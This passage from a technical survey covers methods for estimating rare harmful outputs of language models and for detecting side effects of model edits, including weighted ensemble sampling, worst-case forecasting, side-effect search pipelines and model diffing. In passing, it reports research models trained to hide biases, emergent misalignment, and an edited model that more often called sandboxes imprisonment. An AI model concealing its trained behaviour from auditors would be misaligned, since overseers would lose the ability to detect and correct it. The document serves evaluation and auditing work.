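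All these methods replace the missing data with an assumption that the proposal reaches every important way the model can fail. An edit can make that assumption false. Suppose the editor built the good proposal in the table from the original model, and the edit adds a third harmful answer, C, with a probability of 0.001. If the proposal almost never produces C, the estimate stays at 0.0001 although the true rate has risen elevenfold. The editor should therefore build a new proposal from the edited model, but even that will target only behaviour that the steering or training signal describes.

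### Weighted ensemble sampling

Weighted ensemble sampling, which physicists developed for simulating molecules, draws every token from the model under study. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, adapted it to text. The method works on many partial answers at once:

1. Start N answers, each with a weight of 1/N.
2. Extend them all by a few tokens.
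3. Sort the partial answers into groups according to how likely they seem to end in the behaviour.
4. Resample within each group so that every group has about the same number of answers, and share the group's total weight equally among them.
5. Repeat until the answers are complete, then add up the weights of those that show the behaviour.

Suppose that 4 of 100 partial answers look worrying. Resampling might turn these 4 into 50 copies with a weight of 0.0008 each, and reduce the other 96 to 50 with a weight of 0.0192 each. Half the remaining work then goes into the worrying answers, but their total weight is still 0.04. The choice of groups affects only the precision of the estimate and doesn't bias it, much as the choice of strata doesn't bias stratified sampling of prompts.

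Liu and colleagues tested this on a small story-writing model with a prompt that led to a toxic story about 1.24 times in 100,000. Each run used 14,336 samples. The table shows the average estimate and the standard deviation across 40 runs, both in units of 10⁻⁵. The last row shows the calculated values expected from direct sampling with the same budget.

| Method | Average | Standard deviation | Runs with an estimate of zero |
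|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted ensemble, internal activations then toxicity score | 1.29 | 2.00 | 2.9% |
| Weighted ensemble, toxicity score only | 1.86 | 4.79 | 5.9% |
| Weighted ensemble, random groups | 2.14 | 7.00 | 91.2% |
| Steered proposal (Angell and colleagues) | 1.67 | 3.72 | 10.9% |
| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | 1.37 | 4.31 | 12.5% |
| Direct sampling (calculated) | 1.24 | 2.94 | 84% |

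The best version was about twice as efficient as direct sampling. It grouped early partial answers by the model's internal activations and later ones by their toxicity score. Grouping by the score throughout was 0.38 times as efficient as direct sampling, and grouping at random was 0.18 times as efficient. A short fragment of a story may contain no toxic words yet, so its score poorly predicts how toxic the finished story will be.

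Estimates from the steered proposal and from twisted sequential Monte Carlo, which trains a guide to direct partial answers towards the event, also varied more than estimates from direct sampling should. Even the best method's standard deviation was larger than the probability it was estimating, so a single run could be badly wrong. The average of its 40 runs has a standard error of about 25 percent of the true value, so the average's closeness to 1.24 is partly luck.

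On harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, the best version's average estimates differed from the reference by 14 to 26 percent in the three categories reported, compared with errors of 31 to 129 percent for the steered proposal. The test used only five runs, and the events were not rare, with probabilities between 0.25 and 3.8 percent.

The method has a clearer advantage when the definition of the behaviour changes after sampling. Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold, which made the event more than six times as common. When they reused the old samples, the error of the steered proposal rose from 3 to 58 percent, while that of one weighted ensemble stayed below 4 percent. This matters because an editor often learns what counts as a side effect only after reading the outputs.

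Weighted ensemble sampling relies on early signs of the behaviour. After an edit, a model might begin an answer normally and go wrong in the last sentence, or its activations might no longer separate safe beginnings from dangerous ones. In either case, the estimate would remain unbiased, but it could be noisier than direct sampling, and most runs might miss the behaviour.

### Certain lower bounds for one prompt

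The Clopper–Pearson interval starts at zero when no sampled answer is harmful, but Nazeri and colleagues add a lower bound that can be above zero even then.

One method treats the possible answers as a tree in which each branch adds a token. Suppose a model begins its answer with a certain token 0.1 percent of the time, and 20 percent of those answers continue with a harmful token. That branch alone has a probability of 0.02 percent, so the total probability of a harmful answer is at least that high. The method uses a direction in the model's activations to decide which branches to explore, then adds up the probabilities of the harmful ones it finds.

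The search proves a lower bound rather than estimating it statistically, so the bound has no confidence level. A poor search makes the bound lower, but it is still valid. In one test on Llama-3.2-3B, with a budget of 1,000 generated tokens, the Clopper–Pearson interval ran from 0 to 5.2 percent, and the search proved a lower bound of about 4 × 10⁻⁷. The search did not improve the upper limit, so the range still covered five orders of magnitude. At a temperature of 0.2 instead of 1.0, the lower bound fell to about 4 × 10⁻¹⁹.

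The proof assumes that once the grader would count an answer as harmful, it would keep doing so even if the model went on to retract the answer. In three of the experiments, the grader only looked for certain words, so the bound applies to the appearance of those words and not to useful help.

After an edit, the activation direction may lead the search to the wrong branches. The bound is still valid, but it may be lower for the edited model than for the original only because the search did worse. An editor can avoid this by computing the probability of the same harmful answers under both models. This gives the exact change in probability for those answers, but not for any others.

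### Forecasting the worst inputs

The methods so far study the outputs to a given prompt. Jones and colleagues address the other problem, which is to predict how bad the worst of many future inputs will be. They estimate the elicitation probability p of each test input and convert it to a score

ψ = −log(−log p)

using natural logarithms. The score spreads out small probabilities, so an input can provide information even if it has never produced the behaviour in a sample. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics concerned with the largest values in a sample, suggests that the share S of inputs scoring above ψ often follows a straight line in the upper tail:

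log S = aψ + b

Jones and colleagues fit a and b by least squares to the ten highest scores. To forecast the score that one input in n will exceed, they set S to 1/n, which gives ψ = −(log n + b)/a.

Suppose an editor tests 1,000 prompts and finds that one in 100 has an elicitation probability above 0.01 percent, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 1 percent. Drawing the line through just these two points gives the following forecast.

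| Share of inputs above this level | Score ψ | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (observed) | −2.22 | 0.01% |
| 1 in 1,000 (observed) | −1.53 | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | −0.83 | 10% |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | −0.14 | 32% |

The worst prompt in the test fails once in 100 attempts, but the editor should expect the worst of 100,000 prompts to fail about a third of the time.

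#### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 kinds of dangerous information and used 100 to 1,000 of them to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. Their straight-line forecasts missed by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A baseline that fitted a log-normal distribution to all the test inputs missed by an average of 2.4 orders of magnitude. The straight-line forecasts were within a factor of ten in 72 percent of cases. They were too low in 34 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for the baseline.

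Most forecasts were close, but the average error is large, so the rest must have been far off. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the worst 28 percent missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average.

Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful text, which is easy to compute but excludes other wordings. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers instead sampled answers repeatedly and checked them for a keyword. The forecasts had an average error of only 0.17 orders of magnitude. In 75 percent of cases, they correctly predicted whether the highest probability would exceed 50 percent.

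Angell and colleagues replaced the fixed text with importance-sampling estimates and reported reliable forecasts of the worst case. Their test was easier because they randomly split 7,725 rewordings into a test set and a deployment set only about twice as large, so rewordings of the same question could appear in both.

#### Where the straight line fails

A later test by Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, was much less favourable. They used real WildChat prompts marked as toxic and measured the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters.

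They divide the forecast's error into three main parts. The first is chance variation in the highest test scores, which usually makes a forecast from ten points too high. This fits Jones and colleagues' finding that only a third of forecasts were too low. The second is curvature in the tail, which can push the forecast either way. The last comes from rare kinds of input that occur in real use but not in the test set, and it makes the forecast too low.

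The third error is the most worrying after an edit. Suppose an edit makes half the answers harmful in a language that accounts for one request in 10,000. A test of 1,000 random prompts has a 90 percent chance of including none in that language. The editor would then fit a line to results from undamaged languages and extend it, but 100,000 real requests would include about ten in the damaged one. Sampling rare languages separately helps, but only for groups the editor has thought of. The method assumes that the worst inputs are more extreme versions of inputs already tested, which is false when an edit causes isolated damage.

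Jones and colleagues tested forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude and did not study changes in what users ask. Extrapolating from 1,000 prompts to a billion would span six orders of magnitude.

### How to score an estimate of a rare event

Researchers disagree about which measure of error to use when comparing these methods. Squared error doesn't help because if the true probability is one in 100 million, an estimate of zero has a tiny squared error, even though it means the event can't happen. Comparing logarithms fixes this, but the logarithm of zero is negative infinity, so a single estimate of zero makes a method's average error infinite.

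Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, examine this problem for rare inputs. The task, which Wu and Hilton introduced, is to estimate how often random inputs make a given token the model's top choice. Wu and Hilton scored an estimate p̂ of a true probability p with the Itakura–Saito loss:

p/p̂ − log(p/p̂) − 1

The loss penalizes underestimates more than overestimates. An estimate ten times too low scores 6.7, while one ten times too high scores 1.4. The loss is also infinite when the estimate is zero. Wu and Hilton dealt with that by adjusting each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice.

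Parulekar and Liu propose a loss that stays finite at zero:

∫ (t − p)/(t + ε)^α dt, integrated from p to p̂

The small constant ε keeps the loss finite, and α sets how heavily the loss penalizes underestimates relative to overestimates. The loss penalizes both about equally when α is 1.5, and underestimates more when α is 2.

The choice of α changed which method scored better. Parulekar and Liu compared two methods on transformers with one, two and four layers, using true probabilities from about four billion inputs. Their own method reaches the rare event through a series of less rare steps. An older method recombines parts of the model's activations as if they were independent, and tends to overestimate the probability. With α at 1.5, the new method scored better on two of the models and tied on the third. With α at 2, the older method scored better because its errors were mostly overestimates,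 which are penalized less. Both methods rely on assumptions about how activations are distributed in place of the missing inputs, so an editor would have to check those assumptions again after an edit.

Yang and colleagues are concerned instead that an average over a few runs misses rare, enormous errors. In the earlier example, the poor proposal has an average squared relative error of about 800, almost all of it from the one run in 1,000 that finds answer A. Someone who repeated the test 100 times would usually miss that run and calculate an average of about 0.8. Yang and colleagues instead report the error, in orders of magnitude, that 95 percent of runs stay within. For the poor proposal this is about 1, which correctly describes what an editor would usually get.

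The 95 percent figure shows how far to trust a single run, but it doesn't distinguish overestimates from underestimates, and it becomes infinite if more than 5 percent of estimates are zero. In a check for dangerous side effects, an underestimate is usually worse than an overestimate, so a report should also give the share of underestimates and zeros.

### Comparing the tails of two models

No published study seems to have compared the tails of an original and an edited model to find side effects. The closest result comes from Schwarzer and Niekum, who fine-tuned models to make the straight-line forecast more accurate. In one example, they forecast the highest scores among 2,050 toxic prompts from 250 others. The forecast for Qwen3-0.6B was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low before fine-tuning and within 0.3 afterwards. This edit was meant to change the tail, so the change wasn't a side effect.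 Angell and colleagues cite a 2025 paper on unlearning by Scholten and colleagues, which called for measuring whole output distributions but relied on direct sampling.

Estimating the probability separately for the original and edited models would reveal only large changes. If each estimate has a 95 percent error of 1.2 orders of magnitude, and the errors are independent and roughly normal on a logarithmic scale, the error of their ratio is about 1.2 × √2, or 1.7 orders of magnitude. The edit would have to multiply the probability by about 50 for the editor to be confident that it had changed.

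The comparison between the original and edited models should be more precise if both estimates use the same outputs. The editor can draw answers from one proposal distribution and weight them twice, once with the original model's probabilities and once with the edited model's. If the edit doubles the probability of every harmful answer, the second estimate will be exactly twice the first in any sample that contains at least one harmful answer. The proposal distribution has to cover both models' failures, so half the answers could come from an unsafe version of the original model and half from an unsafe version of the edited one.

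## Searching for side effects nobody thought to test

To choose strata, graders or a proposal distribution, an editor needs some idea of what might have gone wrong. A search can look for side effects without that idea. The editor might have a program compare thousands of answers to find unexpected patterns, or train another program to write prompts until the edited model fails.

A random sample lets the editor estimate how often a failure occurs. A search favours inputs that seem likely to cause failures, so it can show that a failure exists but not how common it is. If a search finds 50 prompts that break a model, there may be only those 50 or there may be millions. When a random sample contains no failures, the zero-failure bound limits how high the failure rate is likely to be, but a search that finds none gives no such limit.

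### Why a finding needs fresh data

Suppose an editor compares 20 answers from the original model with 20 from the edited model on 1,000 traits, such as length, politeness and mentions of the weather. Even if the edit changed nothing, up to about 50 traits will differ significantly at the 5 percent level. A language model that reads the answers and describes the most striking difference has a similar problem, because it picks one pattern from a huge number of possible ones. Testing its description on the same answers would provide little evidence that the edit caused the difference.

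If a described difference arose by chance, it has only a 5 percent probability of passing a test on fresh answers at the 5 percent level. The fresh answers should also come from new prompts, because answers to the same prompt tend to resemble each other.

A search usually produces many hypotheses, though, and 200 false ones would still yield about ten false alarms. A common remedy is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, published in 1995, which controls the false discovery rate and is less strict than the Bonferroni correction. The editor sorts the M p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest i for which

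p₍ᵢ₎ ≤ (i/M) × q

and accepts the first i hypotheses. On average, at most a share q of the accepted hypotheses will then be false. The table shows an example with five hypotheses and a q of 5 percent.

| Rank | p-value | Limit | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004 | 0.01 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.019 | 0.02 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.024 | 0.03 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.041 | 0.04 | No |
| 5 | 0.300 | 0.05 | No |

The Bonferroni limit would be 0.01 for every hypothesis, so only the first would pass. The standard guarantee requires the tests to be independent or positively related in certain ways. It applies to the whole list of accepted hypotheses, so if an editor reports only the three most alarming out of forty, more than 5 percent of those three may be false on average.

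### A pipeline that proposes and tests differences

Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues built a search on these principles in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, published in May 2026. It works as follows:

1. Sort a bank of prompts into clusters with similar meanings.
2. Have the original and edited models answer the same prompts with the same sampling settings.
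3. For each cluster, show a language model 20 answers from each of the two models and ask it to describe how their content differs.
4. Give a second language model the description and a new prompt with one answer, without revealing which model wrote it. The second model scores from 0 to 100 how well the answer fits the description of the original model.
5. Repeat this for 80 to 400 answers, test whether the original model's answers score higher, and apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure with a q of 5 percent.

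They summarize each result with an AUC, which here is the probability that a random answer from the original model scores higher than one from the edited model. Proposing and testing a hypothesis costs about nine cents.

The pipeline is best at finding changes that affect many answers in a cluster. For N scored answers, half from each model, the standard error of the AUC is about 1/√(3N) when there is no real difference. If only one of 135 hypotheses is true, N must be about 400 for an 80 percent chance of detecting an AUC of 0.62. If an edit changes a share s of the answers in a cluster, and the second language model recognizes all of those but scores the others at random, the AUC is 0.5 + s/2. The edit would therefore have to change about 24 percent of the cluster's answers to reach 0.62. Pope and colleagues acknowledge that the pipeline may miss rare failures.

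#### Recovering planted personas

To check that the pipeline works, the researchers compared Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with a copy instructed to answer like a particular kind of person, such as a moral nihilist or someone interested in music. They tested each of 36 personas four times, using prompts about the other 35 personas. On average, 34.6 of the 35 hypotheses passed validation. In every run, at least one hypothesis described the planted persona, according to a language-model judge.

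That is a lenient criterion. If the judge wrongly reported a match 5 percent of the time, independently for each hypothesis, it would find at least one false match among 35 hypotheses in 83 percent of runs. The average recovery rate is more informative. About 65 percent of the prompt clusters led to a hypothesis that described the persona, with rates for individual personas ranging from 10 percent for opposition to LGBTQ rights to 88 percent for a desire to influence the world. The researchers suggest that the model tended not to adopt some personas, which would leave little to find.

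#### Ten factual edits and one unlearned topic

The researchers then studied three real changes to models, using three banks of prompts. Persona contains statements for the model to agree or disagree with, in 135 categories. BOLD contains the opening words of Wikipedia sentences, which the researchers sorted into 50 clusters. TruthfulQA contains questions about common misconceptions, sorted into 15 clusters. The table shows how many hypotheses passed validation, averaged over three runs.

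| Change | Persona (of 135) | BOLD (of 50) | TruthfulQA (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training Llama-3.1-8B on another model's reasoning | 108 | 25.3 | 12.7 |
| Ten ROME edits to Llama-3-8B | 41.0 | 37.3 | 12.7 |
| Unlearning Harry Potter in Llama-2-7B | 0 | 10.0 | 0.7 |

Most of the BOLD and TruthfulQA hypotheses passed after ten factual edits that should have changed very little. One edit changed the place where the theatre director Abel Seyler died to Tirana, the capital of Albania, and another changed someone else's place of death to Tajikistan. After the edits, the model often brought up the politics of Albania, Belarus and the USSR, whatever the prompt was about. When asked to complete sentences about entertainers, it recast them as exiles, political prisoners or victims of assassination. It also turned open questions into quizzes and psychological assessments, and it seemed more likely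 to justify harm.

The usual score for Persona misses nearly all of this. It compares the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the model's next token, and the edits changed it by only about 1.5 percentage points on average. For example, the score for wanting to escape a sandbox (an isolated environment for testing a model) barely changed, but in longer answers the original model discussed sandboxes as a safety tool, while the edited one more often described them as imprisonment.

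The evidence is stronger for some of these side effects than for others. The hypothesis about entertainers had an AUC of 0.88, compared with 0.58 for the one about sandboxes. The researchers attribute the political drift to the edited facts and suspect that the quizzes came from the question format of the edits. Repeating the experiment with ten facts unrelated to Albania or the former Soviet Union would test the first explanation. The number of validated Persona hypotheses also varied considerably between runs, with a standard deviation of 12.

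After the Harry Potter unlearning, effects appeared almost only on BOLD, and none were found on Persona. The model more often left blanks, gave vague completions or got facts wrong. None of the hypotheses mentioned Harry Potter. The differences were mild, and the highest AUC was 0.64.

#### What validation establishes

A hypothesis passes if it helps a language model tell the two models apart, so not every part of it has to be true. For example, a hypothesis might be that the edited model writes about Albania, gives shorter answers and condones deception. It may still pass if only the claim about Albania is true. A language model then summarizes the validated hypotheses as themes, and this final step has no statistical test of its own. An editor who finds an alarming claim in the results should test it separately on new prompts.

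The number of validated hypotheses is also a poor measure of damage, because it depends on which language model does the scoring. Repeating the ROME analysis with two other scoring models reduced the average number per prompt bank from 29.3 to 14.0 with one and 16.7 with the other. With all three scoring models, the reasoning training had the largest effect and the unlearning had the smallest.

### Training a model to find failures

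The pipeline looks for differences in a fixed set of prompts, but an editor can also search for new prompts. Ko and colleagues did this to find "knowledge holes" left by unlearning. A question reveals a hole if it meets four conditions:

- It is a valid question.
- The original model answers it well.
- The unlearned model answers it badly.
- The forget set doesn't contain the answer.

A model learns to write such questions through reinforcement learning. A language-model judge gives the highest reward, 10, when a valid question gets a gibberish reply, a lower reward when the reply is better, and no reward when the question is invalid. The question writer also gets extra reward for variety, which discourages it from repeating one successful question.

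For the model unlearned with RMU, the search collected 1,627 questions that earned the top reward. Removing invalid questions and those the forget set could help answer left 359, and removing near-duplicates left 75. All 75 had already produced gibberish during the search, so the reported failure rate of 98.7 percent was almost inevitable.

The original models' scores on the discovered questions are more informative. Their answers averaged between 5.9 and 7.7 out of 10, and at most 1 percent received the lowest score, so the questions were not simply too hard. But selection can still exaggerate the difference between the original and edited models. Suppose both models produce gibberish at random 1 percent of the time. A search that keeps questions the edited model failed will keep some because of these random failures, and the original model will look better on them because they weren't selected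 for its failures. Drawing new answers from both models before deciding that a question reveals a side effect avoids this bias.

Ko and colleagues also tried to repair one unlearned model by training it on the questions their searches had found. Ordinary training eliminated the worst answers to questions about the forget set's keywords, but the model again gave harmful replies to 10 percent of the forget set. Training it to match the original model's outputs raised that figure to 90 percent. New searches still found failures after both repairs.

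This kind of search finds only the kinds of failure it is rewarded for finding. Here the reward favours gibberish, so the search could easily miss fluent but false answers. The definition of a hole can also vary. For models that process images, *Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models* counts refusals of harmless questions as well as bad answers, and notes that holes can arise from the interaction between an image and a question.

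### Comparing the models' internals

Model diffing means comparing the outputs or internals of two related models to find out what changed. Methods that use internals or token scores can reveal a change before it shows up in sampled answers.

#### Activation differences on unrelated text

The simplest method averages the differences between the two models' activations. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues ran an original and a fine-tuned model on 10,000 ordinary texts and recorded the activations for the first five tokens at a middle layer. For each token position j, they calculated

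δⱼ = average of (h*ⱼ − hⱼ)

where h*ⱼ and hⱼ are the activations of the fine-tuned and original models. They then translated δⱼ into the tokens it most resembles, and added a multiple of it to the fine-tuned model's activations to exaggerate the change. After training on false facts about baking, the tokens included "culinary", and a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist produced a document about baking cakes.

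The researchers gave these results to GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each of 33 models had been trained on. The models had between 1 and 32 billion parameters, and their training data included false facts, harmful advice, and number sequences that produced a preference for cats. GPT-5 identified the general subject or style of training in 91 percent of cases when it could send the models only five prompts. Without the activation results, it did so in 39 percent of cases, even with 50 prompts.

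The traces seem to be a form of overfitting. In two of the three models tested, removing the δ direction from the activations improved predictions on ordinary text, so the trace was itself a side effect. Mixing ordinary text into the training data weakened the trace. When half the training data was ordinary text, GPT-5 no longer identified the subject reliably.

#### Diff Mining

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, found a method that works better on such mixtures and doesn't need activations. It uses logits, the scores that a model gives to possible next tokens before converting them to probabilities. For each token v after a text x, the method calculates

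Δᵥ(x) = ℓ*ᵥ(x) − ℓᵥ(x)

where ℓ* and ℓ are the logits of the fine-tuned and original models. At each position, it records the 100 tokens whose logits rose most, then lists the tokens that appear most often in these records. The researchers recommend using 1,000 texts and the first 30 positions in each. The two models must share a vocabulary, and the editor needs their logits for all of it, which most commercial services don't provide.

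Diff Mining found more relevant tokens than activation differences did at every tested mixture of fine-tuning data and ordinary text, even when there was twice as much ordinary text. A harder test used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained to have 52 biases and then to conceal them. The tokens Diff Mining found matched about a third of the biases. For example, "chocolate" matched a tendency to add chocolate to recipes even when it didn't belong.

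The researchers could compare the tokens with a list of the biases. An auditor without that list would see "aluminum", "iron" and "atomic", but would still have to work out that the model tends to add atomic numbers when it mentions chemical elements.

A variant of the method sorts the tokens into groups that tend to rise together. On a model trained on false facts about both baking and computer code, it produced a group for each subject and a third made up almost entirely of fragments in capital letters, which came from the headings in the training documents. The third group is closer to an unexpected side effect, since nobody set out to teach the model about headings.

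#### Crosscoders

An edit may change several things at once, and an average difference would blend them together. A crosscoder tries to separate them. It learns a large dictionary of features, such as religious language or refusals, and describes each pair of activations with a short list of feature strengths z. It then reconstructs each model's activations from the same list:

â = Dz and â* = D*z

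Each feature has one vector in D for the original model and another in D* for the edited model. If the two vectors are equally long, the feature is equally important in both models. If one vector's length is close to zero, the feature belongs almost entirely to the other model.

*Reviving Your MNEME* (Kassem, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses a crosscoder specifically to find side effects. The crosscoder trains on about 200 million tokens of general text and learns roughly 100,000 features. A language model then describes the features in words and sorts them by subject. On three models unlearned with RMU, the researchers compared the subjects linked to changed features with the MMLU subjects on which the models' scores had fallen. They reported that the two matched with 92 to 98 percent accuracy, compared with 47 percent for random guesses. This is a useful check of the method, but an editor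 could have found the same damage by running MMLU.

The tests on harmful behaviour are harder to interpret. On emergent misalignment, MNEME's accuracy and recall (the share of real cases it identified) were both 68.2 percent, and its precision (the share of its reports that were correct) was 100 percent. These scores are possible only if every test case was real, so a method that reported every case would have had a perfect score.

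Crosscoders can also overlook narrow edits. They learn by reducing the error in their reconstructions, and a small change in a few activations contributes little to that error. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, added a penalty for failing to reconstruct the difference between the models:

‖(a* − a) − (D* − D)z‖²

where a and a* are the real activations. Only features reserved for differences can contribute to this term. The training data also include answers written by each model, which concentrate the differences that the edit caused.

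In tests on ten deliberately altered models with up to 9 billion parameters, Delta-Crosscoder found a feature linked to the alteration in all ten, while no older crosscoder did so in more than six. The researchers confirmed each finding by adding or subtracting the feature. For example, adding one feature to the original model made it agree that professional bakers preheat the oven to 450°F, a false claim it had previously rejected. No feature stood out when they applied the method to two identical models, but this was an easy test because identical models have identical activations on the same text. Comparing two models given different but equally harmless training would be a harder test for false alarms.

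### Whether simple comparisons do as well

In *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) question whether an editor needs such elaborate tools. In their simple method, a language model lists the differences between two models' answers to each of 1,000 WildChat prompts. Software then groups similar differences, and the language model summarizes each group as a hypothesis. The more complex alternative feeds the answers to a third model and looks for internal features that activate more often on one model's answers than on the other's.

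They tested the hypotheses on 500 new prompts. A hypothesis's frequency is the share of prompts on which the behaviour appears, and its accuracy is how often it correctly identifies the model on those prompts. The two methods performed similarly in three model comparisons, although the simple method described behaviour in more general terms. On a model fine-tuned to give risky financial advice, both found the harmful advice, but only the simple method detected that the average answer had shrunk from 496 tokens to 68.

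The hypothesis about harmful advice had an accuracy of 100 percent and a frequency of 3.4 percent, or 17 of the 500 prompts. By the zero-failure bound, its true accuracy could be as low as 84 percent.

Neither method detected that another model had been trained to assume its user was female. The researchers later found that this model never expressed the assumption on their prompts. Both methods did detect that its answers had become shorter and less detailed, and the simple method also detected that it invented more facts. Someone editing a model would want to find side effects like these.

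This result doesn't settle whether a model's internals help, because neither method uses the internals of the models being compared. Minder and colleagues found evidence that activations help, but their baseline was a language model that could examine at most about 70 prompts and answers, rather than a systematic comparison of 1,000. Their task was also to identify what a model had been trained on, which someone editing a model already knows. The MNEME study's baseline was GPT-4o, which guessed the side effects from the type of training without seeing any answers. GPT-4o scored 94.1 percent on one harmless fine-tuning dataset, slightly better than MNEME's 92.9 percent, but only 27.9 percent on emergent misalignment.

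None of these studies tests a method based on model internals against a thorough comparison of answers on the same unexpected side effects. Until one does, the best basis for choosing between the two approaches is the resources each requires.

| Method | What the editor needs from both models | Amount of data |
|---|---|---|
| Kempf and colleagues' simple method | Answers | 1,000 prompts, plus 500 for testing |
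| Pope and colleagues' pipeline | Answers | 16,000 to 82,000 answers per prompt bank |
| Diff Mining | Logits for the whole vocabulary | 1,000 short texts |
| Activation differences | Activations, and the ability to alter them | 10,000 short texts |
| MNEME and Delta-Crosscoder | Activations | About 200 million tokens |

Comparing answers is a sensible first step because it shows what users will see. Diff Mining takes little extra effort for an editor who has the models' weights, and it can suggest subjects to ask about. But the tokens it finds may reflect trivial changes. When Kempf and colleagues looked for the tokens on which two models disagreed most, they found mainly formatting differences. Crosscoders are easiest to justify when an editor suspects a change that the available prompts don't bring out.

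### How prompts limit a search

All of these methods depend on the texts the editor supplies. One hidden bias favoured colour words in Spanish answers, and Diff Mining found tokens about colours only when the researchers used Spanish or multilingual text. Another bias favoured writing probabilities as odds, and it appeared when they used mathematics problems. Pope and colleagues' prompt banks are all in English, so their searches could not have revealed damage to answers in Swahili. Their searches also cut answers off after 112 tokens, so they miss anything that goes wrong later.

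An editor can widen the search by adding prompts in other languages and on other subjects. Testing more clusters makes the significance threshold stricter, so each cluster needs somewhat more scored answers. Going from 135 clusters to 1,000, enough for twenty subjects in each of fifty languages, raises the number needed to detect an AUC of 0.62 from about 410 to 520 per cluster. At around ten cents per hypothesis, searching all 1,000 clusters would cost roughly $100, plus the cost of generating the answers.

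### Why planted changes are easier to find

Researchers usually test search methods on models with planted changes so that they know the right answer, but planted changes may be unusually easy to find. Pope and colleagues' personas came from explicit instructions that could affect almost every answer. Minder and colleagues warn that narrow fine-tuning leaves artificially strong traces, and they found few or none after broad training of the kind used to make chat models. A method that succeeds ten times out of ten on models with planted changes may therefore still miss a weak side effect of an ordinary edit.

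Minder and colleagues recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible while ensuring the model still learns the planted behaviour. An editor can also plant a known side effect, such as worse medical answers in one language, in a copy of their own edited model and have someone who doesn't know about it run the search. Planting weaker and rarer effects would show roughly how weak or rare an effect can be before the search misses it. But the editor can plant only the kinds of damage they have thought of.

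### Turning findings into strata

Once a search has found a side effect, the editor can estimate how common it is by sampling. Suppose the search suggests that an edited model wrongly describes entertainers as political exiles, and that requests for biographies of entertainers make up 0.3 percent of a log. The editor can treat these requests as a separate stratum, draw 200 at random and have both models answer them. If 60 of the edited model's answers contain an invented political history and none of the original model's do, the estimated rate in the stratum is 30 percent, with a 95 percent interval from about 24 to 36 percent. A service with a million requests a day would then produce between about 700 and 1,100 of these false biographies daily.

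The editor has to define the stratum by what the user asks, not by what the model answers. If the stratum consisted of answers that mention exile, almost every answer in it would show the problem. The sample should also exclude the prompts that led to the discovery, because the search selected them for their results.

The rest of the log still needs its own sample, since the search may have missed other failures. Even if a sample of 2,995 answers contained no failures, it would only bound the failure rate there at 0.1 percent. That would still allow almost 1,000 more bad answers a day, about as many as come from the side effect that the search found.
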